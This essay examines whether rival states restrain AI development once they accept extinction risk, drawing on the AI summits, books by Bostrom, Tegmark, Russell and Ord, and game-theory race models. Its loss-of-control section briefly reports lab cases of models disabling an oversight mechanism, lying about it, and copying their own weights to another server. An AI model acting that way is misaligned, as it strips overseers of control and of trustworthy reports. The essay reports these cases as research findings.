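# Does shared recognition of extinction risk lead states to cooperate? The 2025 Paris AI Action Summit as a test

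## Extinction risk from AI and the summits that discussed it

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Experts disagree about whether this could happen. The underlying worry is that people might lose control of the machines they build. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces this worry to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who helped to found modern computing.

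Governments took up the subject together much later, in November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted 27 other countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union at Bletchley Park for the first international summit on the safety of advanced AI. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. The governments at Bletchley Park also called for a regular scientific assessment of AI, which Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, leads with more than 100 experts. Their glossary is the closest officials have to a shared vocabulary.

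### Frontier AI and superintelligence

Most of the debate concerns general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, answering questions and producing computer code. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The governments at the first summit used a slightly wider definition in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which also included specialised models with dangerous abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models of the day.

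Either way, "frontier" is a relative term, because a model that was at the frontier in 2023 has since fallen behind it without changing.

Superintelligence is an absolute term for AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, which Bengio and colleagues define as a hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all such tasks. There will be a frontier for as long as anyone builds AI, but superintelligence might arrive soon, later or never. A government can therefore sign a promise to be careful with frontier AI without taking any view on superintelligence.

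### Loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that would have to hold at the same time for this to happen.

An AI system would first need the ability to escape control, which would require it to hide its actions from its overseers, carry out long plans and survive attempts to shut it down. Researchers have produced crude versions of such behaviour in laboratories. When they told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they did. In at least one other test, researchers presented files to a model as its own code and weights (the learned numbers that make a model work), and the model copied them to a new server.

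The system would also need a tendency to use these abilities against people's wishes. Someone might instruct it to do so, but the more common concern is misalignment, in which a system's goals conflict with the intentions of its developers or users. Developers train a model on examples and feedback instead of writing out its goals, and it can learn the wrong goal. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent could still find its way around, but it ignored the coin and went to the old place because it had learned to reach that location.

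The last condition is opportunity, which depends on where people deploy the system and what they let it do. A system that can rent computing power, run code or operate parts of an energy grid has many more ways to cause lasting damage than a customer service chatbot, and companies in a hurry may grant these permissions before they have good safeguards.

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged, from evidence predating December 2025, that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities relevant to loss of control, but at levels too low to cause it. Such a judgement becomes outdated quickly, because the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019, according to a measurement they cite.

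Loss of control is also distinct from extinction, which is one of its possible results. People might lose control of an AI system and survive, perhaps with much less say over their own future. Some of the experts Bengio and colleagues cite think loss of control could plausibly end in human extinction. Others find this implausible, either because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Much of the dispute is about how capable AI will become, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy it.

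Not everyone defines loss of control so strictly. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, written for the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) include any situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Under that definition, people might still regain control. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compared existing definitions in one of its *All Governances Papers*. They found that some include failures that already happen, while others cover only highly advanced or even superintelligent AI, and they proposed three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Without a shared definition, two ministers could both declare that they take loss of control seriously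 when one means a program that malfunctions for a few hours and the other means human extinction.

### Misuse and the harms already occurring

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, and it does not require the AI to malfunction. Criminals already use AI to write scams and to make sexual images of people without their consent, and attackers with links to states use it in cyber operations. Attackers and defenders can often use the same AI skills, such as finding vulnerabilities in software. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Specialists worry more about biological weapons. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help a novice develop such a weapon.

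The governments at Bletchley Park distinguished "intentional misuse" of AI from "unintended issues of control", and they accepted that either could lead to catastrophic harm. Only misuse requires someone to intend harm, and this difference matters for relations between states. A government can try to stop terrorists or a hostile power from misusing AI while it builds the same technology at home. But if the builders could not control the technology, the government's own project would endanger its own people.

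A third group of concerns is the harm that AI already causes. Much of it comes from misuse, such as fraud. Some comes from errors, such as made-up information or faulty code, and some from people's reliance on AI. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI dropped by about 6% after three months of working with it. The Bletchley Declaration also covers the present-day issues of bias, privacy and human rights.

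Investigators can collect cases of these harms, such as fraud or faulty medical advice, although Bengio and colleagues note that systematic figures remain scarce even there. Human extinction has no past cases to study, so the argument about that risk has to rest on laboratory experiments, models of how events might unfold, and theory. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may adopt rules that are ineffective or harmful, but if they wait for proof, they may leave their people exposed.

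### Joint statements, voluntary commitments, treaties and binding limits

Governments can act together on a danger through several forms of agreement, which differ mostly in what happens to a government that breaks them.

A joint statement is a text that governments endorse without taking on a legal duty. It may well change what they do, but they risk no legal penalty for breaking it. Readers can usually recognise such a text by its verbs. In the UK government's copy of the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders "affirm", "recognise", "support" and "call for", but they never undertake to stop doing anything in particular.

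A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company or government makes without any law to enforce it. Suppose a delivery firm promises the residents of a street that its vans will stay below 20 miles an hour. The promise is specific, so people can check whether the firm keeps it. If it doesn't, they can do little more than complain in public or take their business elsewhere.

The best-known example in AI is from May 2024, when 16 companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East made the same set of promises at the Seoul summit. The text is available as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, and it is more demanding than most joint statements. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit and to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable. A company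 would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its threshold.

The commitments let each company set its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and change its approach later if it publicly explains why. They include no penalties. Bengio welcomed them in the UK government press release that announced them, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, but wrote that regulation would have to accompany a voluntary commitment of this sort. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the AI company xAI, also welcomed them and described them as groundwork for national laws.

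A treaty is a written agreement that is binding under international law on the states that join it. It need not restrict them much. For example, the countries in a road traffic convention have agreed to accept each other's driving licences. A treaty on AI could oblige states only to share research or report accidents.

A binding limit is a legal ceiling that applies to everyone and can be enforced, like a speed limit. For AI, it would restrict what anyone may build, and lawmakers could set it by a model's capabilities, the computing power used to train it, or some other measure. A country can impose such a limit at home through ordinary legislation, but holding rival countries to the same limit would normally require a treaty.

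### The four summits

The outcomes of the summits so far all belong to the two weaker forms.

| Place and date | Host | Official name | Main type of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | Joint statement |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom | AI Seoul Summit | Joint statements by governments; voluntary commitments by companies |
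| Paris, February 2025 | France | AI Action Summit | Joint statement |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit | Joint statement |

Britain called the first summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The Seoul summit, which was partly virtual, followed six months later. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records that ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration, and that 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministers' statement the next day. "The countries that signed at Seoul" can therefore refer to two quite different groups.

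A week before the Paris summit, the secretariat of the Council of the European Union asked member governments' ambassadors to approve the planned statement as a non-binding instrument, according to the Council's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). A note at the head of the statement, in the copy in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), restricts it to civil uses of AI, in line with the earlier summits. The summit statements therefore do not discuss how the great powers intend to use AI in their armed forces.

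The New Delhi summit was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South, as Nolan (2026) notes in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. More than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, far more than endorsed the one at Bletchley Park. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration on inclusive and cooperative AI development* describes the contents as voluntary principles. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026).

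Popular books on AI from 2014 to 2020 implied that governments would get further than this. Governments would accept the danger, see it as a reason for restraint, reach an agreement and make it binding. This raises the general question of whether rival governments restrain themselves together when they accept that a technology could kill everyone.

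## What the books of 2014–2020 expected of governments

Four books introduced general readers to the danger of extinction by AI. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Life 3.0* in 2017. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading textbook on AI, published *Human Compatible* in 2019. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, covered AI alongside engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other threats in *The Precipice* (2020).

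The books are mostly about why the danger is real and what researchers might do about it. None sets out a theory of how states would behave, but their remarks on governments, read together, suggest four steps from accepting the danger to binding limits. Each step depends on the ones before it. If each had a 70% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the chance of all four would be only about 24%, so an author can find every step fairly plausible and still think binding limits unlikely.

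### Accepting the danger

In 2014 Bostrom saw little sign that intelligence agencies were looking for promising AI projects, which he attributed to the common belief that superintelligence was far off. He expected them to start looking if prestigious scientists came to think there was a substantial chance that superintelligence was "just around the corner". Agencies would then probably monitor the researchers, and a government might nationalise any project that made enough progress. If political leaders took the risk seriously, they might also regulate or outlaw civilian work in sensitive areas.

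He then spent about a page on how this could fail. Some breakthroughs are hard to forecast, and officials can be slow to understand what outsiders see clearly. Religious or political controversy could make the topic taboo, a discredited figure could put respectable scientists off it, and companies could lobby to protect a profitable business. Even if the agencies got it right, political leaders might not listen.

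Tegmark started by trying to persuade scientists rather than officials. In 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, and in 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico to make AI safety a mainstream subject. According to the study guide SuperSummary's *Life 3.0*, he wanted to move the conversation "from worrying to working", which meant less arguing about how worried to be and more agreement on research projects. The high point was the announcement of a large donation from Elon Musk. Agreement among scientists might also help with governments, since ministers can use expert disagreement as a reason to wait.

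Russell thought AI researchers needed persuading. He complained that denialism was growing among them, and compared them to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and promises that the bus will run out of fuel first. He found one encouraging sign from a government, China's stated policy of cooperating to "preemptively prevent the threat of AI".

Ord expected governments to neglect the danger, and his main reason has more to do with incentives than with ignorance.

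### Having a motive for restraint

Economists call something a public good if everyone can benefit from it whether or not they pay, as ships do from a lighthouse. Ord argued that protection from extinction is a public good for the whole world, so even well-informed governments will provide too little of it. The United Kingdom has less than 1% of the world's people, so if it paid for a measure that made humanity safer, it would bear the whole cost and receive less than 1% of the benefit. A government that cared only about its own citizens would therefore undervalue the measure by a factor of about 100. Ord put the factor at about 20 for the United States and 5 for China. Each country also has an incentive to free-ride by letting the others pay.

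That predicts some restraint, but too little. If Britain could lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 700,000 of its own people on average, and governments spend heavily to save far fewer. A country that cuts its carbon emissions helps a little, whatever the others do. But if a single careless builder of superintelligence could kill everyone, a country that held back alone might gain almost no safety. Its restraint would be valuable only if the others held back too, so the risk mostly gives it a reason to seek an agreement.

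Russell argued that the race itself gives countries a simpler reason to cooperate. He thought Vladimir Putin was essentially right to say in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world", because a country that kept advanced AI to itself could outcompete all its rivals. But a country loses nothing by sharing human-level AI, Russell argued, so nobody needs to win. If countries race to build it before anyone has solved the control problem (how to keep power over machines more capable than their makers), they will together lose more than they gain, and he put the payoff for everyone at "minus infinity".

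This argument should persuade a government that expects the control problem to be unsolved when the race ends, but one that expects its own engineers to solve it along the way sees a huge prize with some chance of disaster. A government that wants to be stronger than its neighbour also loses more by sharing than Russell allowed. Finally, if extinction were infinitely bad, the slightest chance of it would outweigh any benefit, and no government makes decisions that way.

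Bostrom gave more reasons for doubt. He described a "race dynamic", in which a project puts speed ahead of safety because it fears a rival will overtake it, and he supported this with a simple mathematical model. He thought at least a mild version was likely and a severe one possible. Because fear of the rival drives such a race, it can continue even when every team understands the danger. A country that believed it could make the breakthrough by itself might also be tempted to "go it alone".

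Bostrom did see a selfish reason to cooperate, based on the size of the prize rather than the danger. If nobody else lives in the observable universe, it contains more than one galaxy for every person alive. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies, so a deal that guarantees everyone a share should appeal to nearly everyone. Bostrom added that many people care about rank, and they can't all be at the top, however large the prize. This may be harmless among private individuals, but much of what great powers compete for is rank.

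### Reaching an agreement

Bostrom wrote that international coordination would be more likely with stronger global institutions, wide appreciation of the stakes ahead of time, and a workable way to monitor all serious projects. This is where he comes closest in the book to claiming that awareness brings cooperation, though awareness is only one of the three factors. He thought countries could cooperate even without good monitoring, by pooling their resources in a joint project strong enough to beat any small, secret rival.

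Bostrom took mistrust to be the most serious obstacle. Countries had worked together on the International Space Station and the Large Hadron Collider mainly to share the costs, and neither project had enormous security implications. A member of a joint AI project might worry that its partners would use the project's ideas in a secret programme at home. Bostrom suspected that governments would need a close and trusting relationship beforehand, which rivals lack.

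Timing makes this worse. Bostrom argued that countries would do best to start cooperating early, when nobody knows who will win and each has reason to accept a fair share. But he thought they were unlikely to set up a worldwide arrangement until they took superintelligence seriously and could see how to build it, and by then the leader may know it is ahead. If he was right, countries tend to recognize what is at stake just as the leader is losing its reason to share.

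For the time being, Bostrom proposed only a moral norm, the "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and to serve widely shared ethical ideals. Companies might promise to give away any profits above, say, a trillion dollars a year. States might agree that if one country's economy ever exceeded 90% of the world's, it would share the excess. Such promises would be easy to make, because hardly anyone expects to have to keep them. He hoped governments might later turn the norm into laws and treaties with specific, verifiable requirements. In *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, one participant predicted that everyone would support the principle until somebody gained an advantage, and that the leader would then be unlikely to share.

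Within three years a similar norm had won wide support among researchers. AI leaders and scholars agreed on 23 principles at Tegmark's second conference, at Asilomar in California, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2017), whose three co-founders took part. A California resolution on the legislation tracker LegiScan reprints them. Under the "Race Avoidance" principle, teams that develop AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. The last principle repeats Bostrom's norm almost word for word. The signatories could make commitments for their own teams but not for the American or Chinese government.

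Russell was more hopeful about agreement, at least within industry. He imagined a household robot that finds the fridge empty and cooks the family cat. One such scandal could ruin every robot maker, so companies have a commercial reason to set safety standards together, and he thought something similar might be starting between states. Two pages later he was less sure. Makers of self-driving cars had been cutting corners to be first, and the United States, China, France, Britain and the European Union had all announced large national investments in AI. He also noted that control of AI is spread among many parties, whereas the United States alone had nuclear weapons after the Second World War.

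### Making it binding

Russell doubted that governments could ban general-purpose AI. He valued human-level AI in the thousands of trillions of dollars, which he thought gave companies and governments strong reason to keep developing it. He also argued that progress happens largely on whiteboards in laboratories around the world, and that nobody knows in advance which equations to forbid. Even work on harmless tools, such as medical diagnosis or game playing, often produces general methods. He wrote that if humans could stay in charge only by ending progress in AI, the problem "isn't going to be solved".

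Russell also thought that a softer rule, requiring AI to be safe and controllable, would have carried no weight in 2019, because the words had no precise meaning and engineers had no accepted method for meeting the standard. He wanted researchers first to design "provably beneficial" AI, which would come with mathematical guarantees that it serves human preferences. Regulators could then require software to follow those designs. Under this plan, binding rules depend on a technical solution, and a government's fear of extinction does rather little to bring them about.

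Bostrom thought agencies could keep track of the leading project fairly easily, but that stopping all work would take far wider surveillance, because he assumed that AI research required only a personal computer. That assumption is out of date for frontier AI, which developers train in large data centres. Ord's more ordinary reason for doubt has held up better. He pointed out that the body responsible for the worldwide ban on biological weapons had a smaller annual budget than an average McDonald's restaurant.

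| Claim | Bostrom | Tegmark | Russell | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments accept the danger | Doubts: they could miss it in many ways | Qualifies: persuade researchers first | Qualifies: early signs only | Doubts: expects neglect |
| They have a motive for restraint | Qualifies: a leader may go it alone | Qualifies: urges restraint on research teams | Asserts, while the control problem is unsolved | Qualifies: the motive is too weak |
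| They reach an agreement | Qualifies: needs trust as well as awareness | Qualifies: agreement among researchers | Qualifies: shared interests but many players | Qualifies: states free-ride |
| They make it binding | Qualifies: a norm first, perhaps law later | Qualifies: relies on voluntary principles | Doubts: a ban would be unworkable | Doubts: even an existing ban lacks money |

### Whether the authors were naive

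Carrigan (2023), in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, quotes Bostrom's passage in which governments take notice, monitor researchers and perhaps outlaw civilian work. He finds "political naïveté" in it, not least because Bostrom seems to assume that technology companies are separate from the national security state.

I think Bostrom's defenders would have a good answer to this.

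Carrigan's quotation stops just before the page on how governments could fail to notice. The quoted passage doesn't predict cooperation either. A government that nationalises an AI project or closes civilian laboratories may well do so to build the AI itself. Bostrom also listed ways a powerful state might acquire a foreign project, including theft, kidnapping, bribery and military conquest. He wasn't sure that activists should want governments to notice, since private individuals would have more influence while the major players remained unaware.

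These books hedge their predictions, so "awareness brings cooperation" is an unfair summary of what they predicted, but it is a reasonable description of what most of their remedies assume. Apart from technical research, the books mainly propose spreading concern, building a community that takes the problem seriously, and promoting norms that could become law. Those remedies lose much of their point if recognizing the risk doesn't lead governments to hold back.

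Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, made a more useful criticism when he commented on Bostrom's chapter in *Superintelligence 28*. He thought Bostrom's model of a few teams trading safety for speed was probably too simple, because arms races can come from companies competing for markets, states competing for security, and often both together. He also doubted that safety and capability always conflict. If customers reward careful companies, a company might invest in safety out of self-interest, without any agreement.

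### The claim that the warnings fed the race

An author has to persuade people that superintelligence would be extraordinarily powerful before persuading them that it could kill everyone. Some readers will remember the power better than the danger. Others will believe in both and conclude they should build it before someone careless does.

A general could easily take Bostrom's argument as a reason to hurry. He wrote of a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to let one project dominate the world, and showed how a modest head start might produce it. In one scenario, an AI needs nine months to get from human level to the point where it drives most of its own improvement, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead would then have a strongly superintelligent AI three months before its rival's AI began driving most of its own improvement.

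OpenAI's origins fit the objection fairly well. In February 2015 Sam Altman, later its chief executive, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended *Superintelligence*. In May he told Musk by email that he saw almost no chance of stopping humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others announced OpenAI that December. In 2023 Altman credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI since the early 2000s, with a critical part in the decision to start the company. Altman was needling a critic, so the remark isn't conclusive.

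But the books cannot have started the race. Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014, months before Bostrom's book came out. Money would have drawn other companies in anyway. The warnings may have added a competitor that believed in the danger and raced partly because of it, which would count against the idea that accepting the danger leads to restraint.

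Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied similar reasoning to states in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* he argued that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage", that China is still in contention, and that the free world's survival is at stake. He also took the danger seriously, asking whether humanity would avoid destroying itself along the way. Five months later, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. This timing doesn't prove that the commissioners got the idea from Aschenbrenner, let alone from Bostrom.

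The case for racing to build superintelligence assumes that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that, on those same assumptions, a race increases the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of undermining liberal democracy. Bostrom had written ten years earlier that a country that expects to lose everything may attack while it still can, and that the leader in the race may strike first because it expects this. So a government could have reason to avoid the race even if it trusted its own engineers completely to keep control of the AI. Whether it would do so depends on how likely it thinks such an attack is.

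### The theory restated in 2025

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue with few hedges that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. They hoped the book would rally enough decision-makers and ordinary people to prevent this.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page of the book's online supplement, answers "Not if they understand the threat." It argues that leaders who expect superintelligence to kill them and their children have no reason to rush ahead and every reason to sign a treaty and help enforce it. Even North Korea, it adds, has never used its nuclear weapons against its enemies. If one ruler still did not understand the threat, the powers that did could announce that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence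 as a threat to their lives, and could use military force as a last resort.

Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that if leaders believed AI had a 95% chance of bringing its creator great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, some state might be reckless enough to try building it. They think those odds are badly wrong, but leaders act on the odds they believe in. Even as its most confident defenders present it, then, the theory requires governments to believe that superintelligence would almost certainly cause extinction, not merely that AI could. Yudkowsky and Soares regard it as an open question whether world leaders will come to believe this.

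A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, placed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the tradition of Bostrom, Tegmark and Russell and judged its central thesis unproven. The thesis depends on how hard it is to align AI with human intentions, whether a misaligned AI would manage to overthrow humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system appears. A government can worry about extinction without settling these questions, though it would have to settle them to be as certain as Yudkowsky and Soares.

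Yudkowsky and Soares go much further on enforcement than the earlier authors. They published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* as an example for governments that recognise the danger, while stressing that they are not policymakers or well versed in international law. Jon Bateman, who interviewed Soares for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, summed up the demand as a binding freeze on most advanced AI research. According to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* that he would call the book a success only if it helped bring about an effective treaty that shuts AI down.

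### What the earlier authors say now

Tegmark still has faith in governments. In a talk covered in Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI* (2024), he called the development of AGI a "suicide race" because, he said, whoever builds it first will lose control of it. But he expected the United States and China to ensure safety standards. This is close to the full theory, and it includes a testable forecast about two named rivals.

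In 2019 Russell recoiled from the thought of curtailing AI research. In October 2025 he signed a statement, organised by Tegmark's institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* included the argument that people alive today have a selfish reason to hurry, because nearly all of them will otherwise die within a century, and a superintelligence under human control might greatly extend their lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he judges the timing by the interests of existing people and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, though he would often favour a brief pause before full deployment. An elderly head of state who followed this reasoning could fully recognise the danger and still want the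 technology sooner.

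## When knowledge of a shared danger makes rivals hold back

A head of state who accepts the danger still has to weigh it against the prize and guess what the other side will do. Game theory is the mathematics of choices like this, where each player's result depends on what everyone does. Scholars applied it to arms races and nuclear deterrence for decades before they applied it to AI. It can show which beliefs, besides belief in the danger, would make restraint sensible for a government that cares only about its own country. It can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

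### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up. Two states can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 1. If one races alone and succeeds, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so each gets 1 on average if nothing goes wrong. If something goes wrong, both get −10, regardless of who raced.

The table shows what one state can expect on average, depending on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is.

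| The state's view of the danger | It races, rival holds back | Both hold back | Both race | It holds back, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild: 5% if one races, 7% if both do | 1.4 | 1 | 0.23 | −0.5 |
| Serious: 10% if one races, 15% if both do | 0.8 | 1 | −0.65 | −1 |
| Severe: 10% if one races, 20% if both do | 0.8 | 1 | −1.2 | −1 |

Each figure is a weighted average. For example, if a state with the mild view races alone, it sees a 95% chance of getting 2 and a 5% chance of getting −10, which averages 1.4.

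With the mild view, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It expects 1.4 rather than 1 if the rival holds back, and 0.23 rather than −0.5 if the rival races. Both therefore race and expect 0.23 each, when they could have had 1 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) credits Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher with devising it at RAND in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both kept quiet. The two states in the example race even though they fully understand the danger and can see that the race leaves them both worse off, so explaining the danger to them again would not change their choice.

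Under the serious view, a state prefers to hold back if its rival does, because racing alone is worth only 0.8. If the rival races, the state prefers to race too, because −0.65 is less bad than −1. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both stable. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but who may chase a hare if they doubt each other. Writers on AI also call it a trust dilemma or a coordination game. A state should hold back only if it is at least 64% sure that its rival will do the same.

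With the severe view, holding back is always best, and the states need neither trust nor a treaty.

In both the serious and severe views, one state racing alone creates a 10% chance of catastrophe. A second racer adds five percentage points in the serious view, which isn't enough to deter it, and ten in the severe view, which is. But if a single careless builder could kill everyone, a second adds little to the danger. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% whether one state races or both do. A state facing a racer would get a payoff of −5 by holding back and −4.5 by racing, so it would still race.

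A greater danger reduces how much reassurance a state needs before it holds back. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% whether one state races or both do, a state has to be 82% sure that its rival will hold back too. If the chance is 50%, being 9% sure is enough. In this example, greater fear makes an agreement much easier to reach, but it doesn't always remove the need for one.

### What one doubter does to the others

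Now suppose the two states disagree, with one taking the serious view and the other the mild view. The state with the mild view will race whatever the other does. The worried state knows this, and its best reply is to race too, just as it would if it were not worried. If it took the severe view instead, it would stay out, but the other state would then race alone and everyone would still face the danger.

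Two worried states can also end up in a race. Suppose both take the serious view, but one thinks there is a 40% chance that the other is secretly a doubter. It can then be at most 60% sure that the other will hold back, which is below the 64% it needs, so it races. The other state may foresee this and race for that reason alone. For both to hold back, each government has to accept the danger, know that the other accepts it, and know that the other knows this. Abraham and colleagues call this common knowledge, and think the United States and China would need it, along with ways to check on each other, before they could cooperate on AGI.

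Governments can't create common knowledge just by saying they are worried. Every state in the table does better if its rival holds back, including a state that plans to race. A government that means to hold back and one that means to cheat therefore have the same reason to make a solemn speech about the danger. A speech is better evidence of a government's intentions if making it has a downside for that government, such as limiting what it can do at home.

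Whether a state holds back depends on the size of the prize as much as the danger. If the prize for winning is 2, a state will match its rival's restraint once it believes the chance of a lone racer causing catastrophe is above 8.3%. If the prize is 5 and nothing else changes, that threshold rises to 26.7%, and both the serious and the severe view produce a prisoner's dilemma. This is a problem for anyone trying to frighten governments into restraint, because warning them about the power of superintelligence can also raise the prize they see in it.

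The more harmful a catastrophe would be, the less likely it has to be before a state will match its rival's restraint. If the payoff from a catastrophe is −100 instead of −10, and the prize is 2, the chance of catastrophe needs to be only about 1%. A government's choice therefore depends heavily on how much worse than defeat it thinks extinction would be.

### Racing to the Precipice

The mathematical model behind Bostrom's remarks on races comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). It describes how careful competing "teams", which could be companies or countries, would be in a race already under way.

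Each team's capability is drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

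A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival does, where *e* stands for enmity. Everyone gets 0 in a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, so it loses ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that is more than 1. Teams are therefore more careful when skill counts for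 more than haste, when they dislike each other less, and when there are fewer of them.

Surprisingly, teams can take large risks even when they can see how far the others have got. Suppose that every team knows every team's capability, that enmity is 1, and that the leader is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, the runner-up could overtake it only by dropping to zero safety, which would guarantee a disaster, so the runner-up doesn't try. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would have a reason to lower its own safety level and overtake. The leader therefore accepts a 70% chance of disaster, and if the two were level it would take no precautions at all.

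For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the model's chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. Informed teams can see when the race is close, while uninformed teams act as if it were an average one. Halving enmity lowers the 42% to 23%, while increasing the number of teams to five raises it to 67%. Ignorance is always safest in the model, but when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

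This result may not apply to arms control, which also depends on letting rivals see what the others are doing. Arms control requires rivals to learn whether promises have been kept, while the teams in the model learn how capable their rivals are. Those teams have made no promises, and they can respond to what they learn only by speeding up or slowing down.

Armstrong and colleagues' model is a poor test of whether fear of extinction leads to restraint, because in the model a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. It leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, and it also cannot represent teams that would much prefer defeat to extinction. It does show that teams can know the exact odds, choose sensibly, and still together create a very high risk of disaster.

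### Models in which extinction is worse than defeat

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction by allowing the harm from losing control to exceed the benefit of winning. In its model, two states choose between pausing completely and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and both are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, the paper's formulas imply that a mutual pause becomes stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. But a state would pause while its rival raced only if losing control were about 8.9 times as bad. Between those two figures the states are in a stag hunt, so over a wide range of beliefs the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to pause.

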